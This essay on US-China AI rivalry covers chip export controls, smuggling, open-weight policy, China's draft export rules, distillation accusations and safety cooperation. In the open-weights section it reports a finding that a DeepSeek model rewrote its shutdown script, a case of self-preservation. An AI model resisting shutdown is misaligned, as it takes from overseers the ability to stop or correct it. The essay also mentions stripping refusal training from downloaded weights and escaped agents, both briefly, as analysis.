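
### Are Chinese developers short of compute?

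The best evidence comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told an interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research while his own team used most of its chips to meet customer demand.

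These statements might be partly lobbying, since Chinese companies wanted Beijing to let them buy H200s. But a company that depends on investors and customers gains little by saying a shortage is hurting its product. Eddie Wu warned Alibaba's investors about its building targets on the day the November rule took effect. His warning is especially useful evidence because he linked it to changing rules on compute.

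Lin's complaint also shows why a chip shortage may not appear in tests of a country's best model. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one has only a tenth as many chips to run them on. Its developers can match the other's benchmark scores but must turn away customers, charge more or limit the length of answers. People who think power comes from adoption would consider this a more serious handicap than a weaker model. The controls are also harder to present as a narrow safety measure, because they would affect Chinese hospitals and factories as well as laboratories and the army.

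### What the gap between models can and cannot show

Chinese models are four to nine months behind American ones. Critics of the controls say this gap is too small for the controls to have worked, and supporters say it exists because of them. Nobody knows how big the gap would have been without the controls, so its size doesn't show which side is right.

The effect of restricting chips would be hard to see, because even a very large shortage would look like a modest delay. If better methods and bigger clusters together multiply the effective compute behind the best models by ten every year, effective compute doubles about every 3.6 months. A country with half as much compute as the leader and equally good methods would then be about 3.6 months behind. A country with a seventh as much, which is roughly the gap between Chinese and American firms' totals by Kahl's figures, would be about ten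 months behind.

If the controls halved China's compute, they would have added 3.6 months to the gap. But testers' estimates of the gap in 2026 differ by more than that, depending on the model and the test, so even an effect that large could go undetected.

Factors other than chip controls also affect the gap between American and Chinese AI. Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, so a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap even if China's access to chips stayed the same. Chips last for years, so a new control has little effect at first on companies that stocked up. DeepSeek built its successful early 2025 model with H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The model showed how much Chinese engineers could do with those chips, but it is poor evidence about the tighter rules that followed.

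The more useful evidence is on the controls' direct effects, such as how many chips Chinese companies have, how much extra they pay for smuggled ones, and how often they ration their services. If smuggled chips sold at the ordinary price, for example, the controls could not be having much effect.

### How soon could China do without foreign chips?

China's chipmakers are expanding fast from a low base. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

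SMIC and others aim to increase output fivefold, but that would still leave a large gap. Huawei's computing capacity is an estimated 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and the same estimate shows its share falling in 2027. Even a fivefold increase from the 2026 level would raise Huawei's share to only 10% if Nvidia's capacity doubled. Doubling is not an exaggerated assumption, since Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October 2026. Huawei's supply is therefore unlikely to come close to Nvidia's for several years.

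Chinese chipmakers don't have to match Nvidia's output to meet some of China's needs, though. They already supply about two-fifths of their home market, and a tenth of Nvidia's output would be plenty if China's government only wanted chips for its army and a few leading laboratories. Chip restrictions are most effective against a country trying to spread AI through its whole economy or match American spending on research.

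Critics also say the controls speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to slow. Huawei found customers in China more easily once they could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued in October that further restrictions on machines would make China develop competing tools faster (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Both effects are probably real, but Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before 2022. The chip controls increase demand for Chinese substitutes, but demand alone doesn't create the machines needed to make them, and restricting those machines slows production.

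Nvidia and ASML both say that restricting their own product would backfire, but their arguments conflict. Nvidia says that American chips keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That dependence would end sooner if ASML freely supplied the chipmaking machines that Huawei's manufacturers need. Nvidia's approach would be most likely to work if China could buy the chips but not the machines, which is close to the opposite of what ASML wants.

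### Does enforcement work?

In 2025 researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huawei also got around the ban on its use of TSMC. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors, and TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design company it suspected of being the go-between. In response, BIS now requires factories to check who designed an advanced chip and who owns the designer.

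Evidence from 2026 also casts doubt on how well the restrictions work. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's powerful B300 chips were found in a data centre that China Telecom, a state-owned company, was using. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of those chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The deals were worth five times what Nvidia earned from its licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. Most of Megaspeed's chips may well have stayed in South-East Asia, but Chinese companies could rent them there.

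Controls still have some effect when enforcement is porous. Smugglers charge extra, can't offer repairs or software support, and have trouble delivering the tens of thousands of identical chips that a big training cluster needs. Renting chips was a bigger gap in the controls because it was legal and came with technical support.

The November rule should make large rentals harder to hide, because a data centre with thousands of chips needs a building, a power supply and a supplier who now has to ask questions. The rule is weaker against chains of intermediaries. A supplier can ask a Malaysian data centre for its list of customers, but some of those customers will have customers of their own. Chinese developers could also find investors to own a company on paper while the developers used its chips.

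Congress is considering a more direct solution, the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that such tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign cloud customers to use its tracking software, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. So at least some tracking is feasible, though software on a smuggler's machine is easier to defeat than a feature built into the chip.

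American policies have also conflicted with each other. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter, equivalent to nearly 90,000 H200s at an assumed price of $27,000 each. That is about 120 times the amount a Chinese company may now rent in Malaysia without triggering a licence requirement. The two policies are consistent only if the government prefers chips it has approved and taxed to chips it can't track.

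### Is the delay worth the cost?

The cost to Nvidia is small at the moment. Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion quarterly revenue. The company expects no data centre revenue from China next quarter but still forecasts growth, because other customers will buy every chip it can make. The cost could rise if the American boom ended and Nvidia needed buyers.

The chip industry's broader complaint about export controls concerns sales outside China. SIA (2024), the trade association for American chipmakers, told BIS that overseas markets account for 75% of US chip sales and fund the industry's research. This is a weak argument for selling advanced AI chips to China but a stronger one against a rule like the Diffusion Rule, which covered nearly every country. Equipment makers have more at stake in China than Nvidia does. China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2025,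 and the company expects about 20% in 2026.

Huang replies that sales keep Chinese developers using American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* counters that Chinese companies already depend on American chips, which is why they smuggle them, and that Beijing is spending heavily on a domestic industry anyway. This is a good objection to the claim that sales would stop China's chip programme, but sales could still slow it, because Huawei's engineers learn from customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia chips.

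China can also retaliate against the United States. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Beijing particularly objects to Washington telling companies in other countries whom they may serve, though China's own suspended rules on rare earths would have done the same. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China's suspension of an export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need, was due to expire in late November. An economist quoted there argued that Beijing needed to hold off on reviving its rare earth controls because reviving them would destroy the trade truce.

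Whether a few months of delay justifies these drawbacks depends on what the United States does with the time. Aschenbrenner would use it to finish first, and Amodei wants it partly so that democracies have room to slow down. The delay is less useful to someone who thinks AI will change economies over decades, because China would have the same chips long before the contest was over. The delay also deprives Chinese people of better medicine and services. An American official will probably ignore that loss, but someone who supports controls for safety reasons shouldn't.

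### Control, diffusion or leverage

Americans are similarly divided over what to sell to other countries. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) draws on dozens of interviews to identify three strategies for exporting AI to countries that are neither close allies nor enemies. These strategies would apply, for example, if a Malaysian company asked to buy 10,000 advanced chips for a new data centre near Johor.

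Supporters of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of trusted allies, so they would refuse to put them in data centres elsewhere. The host government might steal model weights or seize the building, and Chinese spies would find it easier to get in. Some people who worry about AI safety agree, because every new country with a frontier programme makes a race harder to slow. The strategy appeals to those who expect dramatic breakthroughs soon, because they see even a short delay to a rival as valuable.

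Supporters of diffusion, meaning wide export, would sell the chips quickly because if the Americans hesitate, Huawei may eventually win the customer and become hard to dislodge. Winter-Levy reports that they cite two historical warnings. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign rivals grow, and Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly limited the market for British firms. Technology companies favour this strategy, as do analysts who expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity.

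A supporter of leverage would sell the chips in return for political concessions. Malaysia might have to track them, protect model weights and report incidents. A more ambitious negotiator might ask it to drop Huawei or support American positions at the UN. It is hard to judge how badly the customer needs the chips. Washington loses leverage if it asks for too little, and the customer turns to another supplier if it asks for too much. Bargaining also takes time, as Microsoft found when it waited for licences to supply its Emirati partner, G42.

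All three would say they want the United States to lead. The first takes leading to mean having unmatched capability, the second supplying the world, and the third setting the rules. Each also makes an assumption about how long American chips will remain hard to replace. If Huawei could export good chips in large numbers by 2028, refusing the Malaysian company would achieve little, and the United States would not have long to bargain.

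In practice, policy mixes the three. The Diffusion Rule used caps as a form of control, but it also gave Washington leverage by letting buyers get more chips if they met security conditions. Winter-Levy had quoted an industry source's warning that such caps would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusted each country. Polish and Swiss officials had reason to agree, since the rule capped chip sales to their countries.

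In July 2026 the Trump administration made it easier to sell Nvidia chips to the UAE, partly because the Emirates had become important to its strategy towards Iran, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). This used chips as leverage in a broad sense. The November rule imposed controls on Malaysia and also gave the US some leverage, because BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls when it judges applications. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule's exemption for American recipients helps Amazon or Google compete against a local company that has to wait for a licence, so Malaysian officials could reasonably suspect that security wasn't the only motive.

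### The allies who make the machines

The Netherlands has less choice than Malaysia about being involved in chip restrictions, because ASML's machines are the tightest chokepoint in chip production. The Dutch government already bans sales of EUV machines to China and requires export licences for some of the older deep-ultraviolet immersion machines that SMIC relies on. Washington wants it to go further.

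The MATCH Act would set a deadline for getting allies to adopt restrictions comparable to America's. The Senate's version would give American officials 150 days to persuade them, with a possible extension of 90 days. If the officials failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions directly to the foreign companies. The bill also covers repairs and software updates, which could matter more than new sales because China already owns many ASML machines and needs the company's help to keep them running well.

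The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the act from passing. The Dutch position has a commercial motive, and Berendsen was speaking in the home country of ASML's affected customers. But it also raises a fair question about who decides on Dutch exports. A Dutch government might agree that SMIC shouldn't have the machines and still object to an American law that overrides Dutch licences. After the June order on Fable 5, European governments are unlikely to dismiss that objection as a technicality.

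American supporters of the bill can answer that the alternative is unfair to their own companies. If American toolmakers stop selling to a Chinese factory and Dutch or Japanese ones don't, the factory still gets its equipment and only the American companies lose sales. Incomplete controls can cost American companies nearly as much as complete ones while having little effect, which is why most supporters of controls care so much about allies' cooperation.

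By early December congressional leaders had cleared the MATCH Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing had objected to adding export controls to the defence bill since July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The negotiators' one concession to ASML and its competitors was to replace an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get American permission. If the defence bill became law at the end of December with the Senate's deadlines intact, the Dutch government would have until late May 2027 to reach an agreement, or late August with the extension.

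## Sharing or withholding frontier models

Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but anyone with a copy of a trained model can duplicate the file. Governments that restrict chips must therefore decide separately how to control models, and in 2026 both the United States and China tightened their policies on sharing them.

"Sharing AI" may mean any of four things. A developer can publish a model's weights. It can keep the weights and let customers use the model on the developer's computers (hosted access). It can publish the research and methods behind the model, or it can share safety knowledge, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

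### What each kind of sharing gives away

Publishing weights is permanent because the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies. A rival can run the model, adapt it and study its structure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the training data and code usually stay private. The weights alone therefore don't show a rival how to build the next version. The weights also lose value over time. If Chinese open models match today's American frontier in four to nine months, they will be worth much less after a year.

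Hosted access is the easiest kind to stop. In June, for example, Anthropic switched off two models in one evening. A rival with an account gets useful work from the model at the seller's price, and the seller can watch for misuse. But the rival keeps the answers it has received and can train its own models on them.

Published methods are as hard to take back as released weights, and a good method may help a rival more, because it improves every model the rival builds afterwards. How much it helps depends on whether the rival has the chips to use it. Secrecy may not protect a method for long, as DeepSeek's release of a competing model soon after OpenAI's o1 suggests.

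The owner of safety knowledge cannot take it back after sharing it, but will seldom want to. How much a rival gains from a safety technique depends on whether it also makes the rival's models more useful.

### The case for publishing weights

Developers can become loyal to a free model, much as they did to Nvidia's CUDA platform. The model's publisher gains influence and may set informal standards, but it earns little directly because anyone can run the model without paying.

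Publishing a model also lets outsiders check it. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Researchers who can test only a hosted model may never see how it behaves without those filters.

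Downloadable models appeal to smaller states and companies mainly because they offer independence. A hospital in India could keep running its copy even if the developer went bankrupt, and European governments are looking for this kind of fallback.

ChinaTalk describes the Chinese companies that publish their models as fast followers that gave up revenue in return for trust, global adoption and a well-known brand. A foreign bank that would not send its data to a server in Hangzhou may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own server. Publishing also suits companies that are short of chips, because the users supply the computing power. Alibaba has struggled to serve its customers in China and could hardly have served the millions who downloaded Qwen.

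China's government has supported the release of open-weight models without promising to allow it forever. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi called for openness and then, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, turned to security and control. Chinese law likewise directs officials to give development and security equal weight. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance the two, although some observers took Xi's call for openness as Beijing's final word.

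Evidence of Chinese models' use abroad comes mainly from download counts and from companies, such as Airbnb, that have named their supplier. Both are poor measures, because many downloads go unused, while one copy on a company's server may handle millions of requests that outsiders cannot count. Chinese models clearly have many users abroad, but nobody knows what share of the world's AI use they account for.

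### The case against

Some people who use openly published models are people the developers would never have chosen. Researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it in China.

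Users who download a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and the download doesn't include the filters that surround a hosted model.

Supporters of publication reply that a hacker denied one open model will use another. This is a good argument only when a similar model is already available, so it doesn't apply to the first model with a new ability. DeepSeek based its release policy of 3 December 2026 on this distinction. The policy requires separate approval for hosted access and publication. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will remove its outside filters and compare it with competing models on cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

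| Level | The model's ability in a given area | Conditions for publishing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | weaker than the strongest open model | standard procedure |
| L2 | equal to or better than the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | safeguards, testing without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | equal to or better than the leading closed models | evidence of a safety margin below critical thresholds, and the committee's approval |

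The policy has an obvious merit, since a model that is mediocre on average might still be the best open tool for hackers. Its weakness is that the risk levels depend on how strong other companies' models are. If another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next one may drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The highest levels shift in the same way when American companies improve their closed models, though the world's hospitals may be no better defended by then. DeepSeek also relies on its own experts' judgement and hasn't committed to publishing the full safety analysis for its strongest models, so outsiders will have to take much on trust.

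### How Washington has responded

US administrations have been more relaxed about open weights than about chips. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised President Biden to monitor open models rather than restrict them, and his Diffusion Rule restricted closed weights but not open ones. The Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan went further and encouraged American developers to release open models, partly because these could become global standards. The month after the plan came out, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first open language models since 2019. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also working with developers to expand access to open models. Nvidia benefits from these models regardless of who develops them, because users need chips to run them.

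Officials have been less sure what to do about Chinese model weights. Several states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in 2025. These bans keep officials' data out of China but don't affect weights that an American company runs itself. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

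Listing DeepSeek would restrict what Americans sell to it, but they could still download its models. Banning the weights would be a bigger step, and Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether such a ban could be implemented. Officials could stop government contractors from using Chinese models and tell American sites to remove them. They would have much more trouble finding the copies already on private servers, or the thousands of models that other developers have built from them.

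### Beijing's draft controls

The more surprising restrictions came from China. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 relate to AI. A large model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

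- Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten, in overall performance or in something narrower such as efficiency or volume of use.

ChinaTalk found that no published Chinese model had reached the first threshold, since the largest training runs used about a fifth as much compute. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold since mid-2024, though a developer could stay under it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is the hardest to avoid, because several organisations publish rankings and a model might qualify through any of them.

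Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be how the ministry intends to cover free downloads. The draft exempts models that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish new ones quickly.

Foreigners could still use the strongest Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which the draft does not cover. Chinese companies would then sell access to their best models but keep the weights, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This would be a worse kind of dependence for foreign users than relying on a downloaded copy of Qwen, because Alibaba would see the data they sent to its hosted service and could cut them off overnight. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing does not want to stop the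 flow of models abroad now but has made clear that it could.

Some companies have already become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg) reported in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The proposed ban may explain this, but Alibaba was also losing money on its models and had reason to prefer paying customers.

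### Selected users first

American developers have turned to staged access for models with strong cyber abilities. A developer first gives the model to a small group of defenders so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and releases it more widely only once repairs are under way or better safeguards are ready. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it kept out of general release.

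Early access helps defenders only if it gives them a head start on attackers. Open models are about seven months behind on simulated network attacks, so a company that gets access in the third month after a model appears has about four months before attackers can download something comparable. A small water company may never get early access, but it benefits if the makers of its software do. Widely used software suppliers are therefore better early users than companies that can protect only themselves.

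Sharing a model only with defenders is difficult because somebody has to decide who counts as one. The same skill can be used to find a flaw and repair it or to find a flaw and exploit it, so the developer must judge users' intentions. Most of the strongest models come from American companies, which know American organisations best, and the June order showed that Washington may overrule their choice of foreign partners. Competitors may also suspect that a developer's safety policy is also a way of favouring large customers.

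Chinese developers have tried to make the models themselves less dangerous. Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Removing a capability is more robust than training a model to refuse, because it leaves hostile users less to unlock, but someone with the weights, suitable data and enough chips could train the capability back in. Removal also denies the capability to defenders.

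Z.ai combined the two approaches. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. This gave those organisations some time to prepare, though apparently not much, given the Firefox attacks that Epoch reported in October.

### How distillation works

Staged access and hosted access both assume that a developer can let people use a model without giving it away. Distillation makes that less certain. It works like this:

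1. A developer collects questions that its own model, the student, answers badly.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and records the answers.
3. It scores the answers and throws out the poor ones.
4. It trains the student to produce the good ones.

Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, saves the developer much of the expensive work of finding out what a good answer looks like. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.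 Distillation can't reproduce all the original model's abilities, and the new model still needs chips.

Distillation is a common technique. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that the major developers routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does with Gemini Flash, and that academics distil other companies' models for research. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service, especially by using false identities.

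### The American accusation and China's reply

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so no single account would necessarily have looked suspicious. Michael Kratsios repeated the charge from the White House in April. He argued that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

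The most detailed version of the accusation came on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. According to MeriTalk, the agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two further claims, that developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among themselves and that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

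China's Commerce Ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry has a point about the technique, which the American advisory itself accepts as legitimate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But the reply doesn't address the fake accounts. Beijing made a similar complaint in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). That complaint supports the ministry's argument if Beijing meant that everybody does this, but undermines it if Beijing meant that the Americans had done wrong.

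Just Security published a stronger argument for government action, based on the United States' own interest in keeping advanced AI capabilities out of China's military and intelligence systems. That interest exists regardless of Anthropic's losses or any breach of terms of service. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to any model the Chinese army can download for free.

### How much does distillation explain?

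One American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement.

DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would have added less than a thousandth to that total. But post-training uses far less data than pre-training, and a few thousand excellent examples can make a difference there, so token counts alone don't show how much Claude's answers would have helped.

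In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan predicted that blocking distillation should soon slow the smaller updates that depend on post-training, while limits on rented compute should do more to delay the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and a source blamed the new chip rules for a possible slip into 2027. But the two pressures arrived within three months of each other, so the next few releases won't show clearly which one caused the delays. If the minor updates stayed on schedule and only the flagships were late, that would count against the official's view.

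### What could stop it

Companies can look for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and hide the step-by-step reasoning that makes the best training material. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract that reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. According to Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, Anthropic also experimented with identifying which users of its Claude Code assistant were in China. Identity checks catch careless users, but a determined developer can buy access through a reseller in another country. Each check also makes American models less convenient for the foreign customers Washington wants to win.

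The US government could use the Entity List but has so far held off to avoid upsetting its talks with Beijing. It has also tried persuasion. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, so they would apparently welcome a rule.

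An agreement on fraud might be easier to reach than one on distillation. Both governments could punish the use of false identities and stolen payment details without deciding whether a model's answers are anyone's property. Such an agreement wouldn't stop a company from paying for its own account and saving the answers, but it would make large-scale collection slower and easier to detect.

Zhang sees the dispute as part of a wider disagreement about access. He says the American approach starts from security and gives access to trusted partners, while the Chinese approach starts from development and favours wide participation. That contrast has weakened since he wrote in July, because Beijing has proposed licences for its own best models. His observation that most developing countries want affordable tools and the freedom to deal with both sides has held up better.

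### Safety knowledge that rivals can share

Some things may be worth sharing with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of joint safety research. It could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. They then assess four areas of research for these risks.

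| Area | What the rivals would work on | Main danger | Suitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | ways to check claims, such as how much compute a training run used | inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or one side hides a back door in the method | better |
| Protocols | common safety procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an incident | governments bend the rules to favour their own companies | better |
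| Infrastructure | shared software or computing clusters | a partner uses them to build stronger models | harder |
| Evaluations | tests of what models can do | the test methods improve the rival's models or reveal secrets | harder |

Verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation because they mostly confirm or organise what the parties already know. If Chinese and American engineers agree on a way to prove how many chips a training run used, neither side's models become more capable. Bucknall and colleagues propose that they develop such methods in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make back doors harder to hide.

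Sharing evaluations can give away useful or sensitive information. To find out the worst a model can do, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and their techniques work just as well for anyone who wants that performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and some developers now build the instruction in. A good test of biological or nuclear knowledge also reveals what the testers consider dangerous. Rivals could avoid both problems by sharing tests for bias or false statements, or by sharing software for running tests but not the sensitive questions.

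Scott Bessent's offer in November to exchange best practices for testing advanced models therefore falls partly in the more difficult half of the table. General advice on how to organise tests would be a protocol and cause little trouble. Detailed methods for drawing out cyber abilities would be more difficult to share, and officials would have to decide in advance how much to disclose. The incident channel announced in September belongs with protocols.

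Making models follow instructions is the hardest case. Much of this work relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite the method as a safety technique that also improves performance.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that the United States told the Soviet Union about, are a useful test of this idea. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American approach to them in a public speech in December 1962.

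Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons why this was possible. Both sides could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States also didn't need to know whether the Soviets would install the locks. It would lose almost nothing if they didn't, so it didn't need the trust that a treaty would have required.

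Some AI safety knowledge passes the same test. A procedure for cutting off an agent that has escaped from its test environment would protect the rival's neighbours, takes a few pages to explain and doesn't make the agent more capable. Standards for protecting weights against theft might also pass, as long as neither side describes its own defences, because a dangerous model stolen by criminals from a Chinese laboratory would be a problem for Americans too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fails because the knowledge that makes a model obedient also makes it easier to sell.

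The comparison also has a weakness. A reliable lock may make leaders comfortable keeping more bombs ready to fire, but reliable control over AI agents could increase deployment much more, since armies and companies hold back partly because they don't trust the agents they have. Someone who wants to slow the race might therefore hesitate to share even a perfect off switch. I think it is still worth sharing, because governments under pressure will probably deploy agents whether or not they can control them.

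Cooperation on nuclear safety went deeper after the Cold War. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes four symposia that American and Russian scientists, engineers and officials held between October 1993 and March 1994, two in each country. The participants compared methods for analysing nuclear risks and for judging the reliability of people who handled weapons. Their governments let them exchange sensitive but unclassified material while diplomats prepared formal negotiations. By then Russia was in economic crisis and the two countries were no longer enemies, so the symposia are weak evidence of what Washington and Beijing would accept today. The 1962 speech is the closer precedent, and it suggests starting with ideas that either side could publish now.

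### How the schools judge each kind of sharing

People within a school disagree, and few of these judgements are absolute. The table gives the answer that fits each school's main concern.

| School | Model weights | Hosted access | Research and methods | Safety knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive lead | Withhold, because a rival could start from the leader's position | Limit to trusted users, because rivals can train on the answers | Withhold, because a key idea fits into one phone call | Share what adds no capability, because a rival's accident could hurt the leader |
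| Market share | Publish the cheaper models, because they attract developers to the rest of the stack | Sell widely, because customers bring revenue and some will stay | Mostly withhold, because competitors would sell the same thing for less | Share, because buyers prefer products they trust |
| Adoption | Publish, because companies can adapt a model to their own work | Sell widely, because small firms have no chips of their own | Share, because it trains the engineers who put AI to use | Share, because hospitals and banks won't use what they can't trust |
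| Sovereignty | Welcome, because no foreign government can switch off a copy | Use with a fallback, because a foreign government can cut it off | Share with partners, because they can then build models together | Share, because a state needs its own testers to judge foreign models |
| Cooperation | Withhold the most dangerous, because no agreement can recall them | Allow in stages, because the developer can still stop misuse | Share selectively, because faster progress leaves less time for safety | Share most freely, because both sides lose from a disaster |
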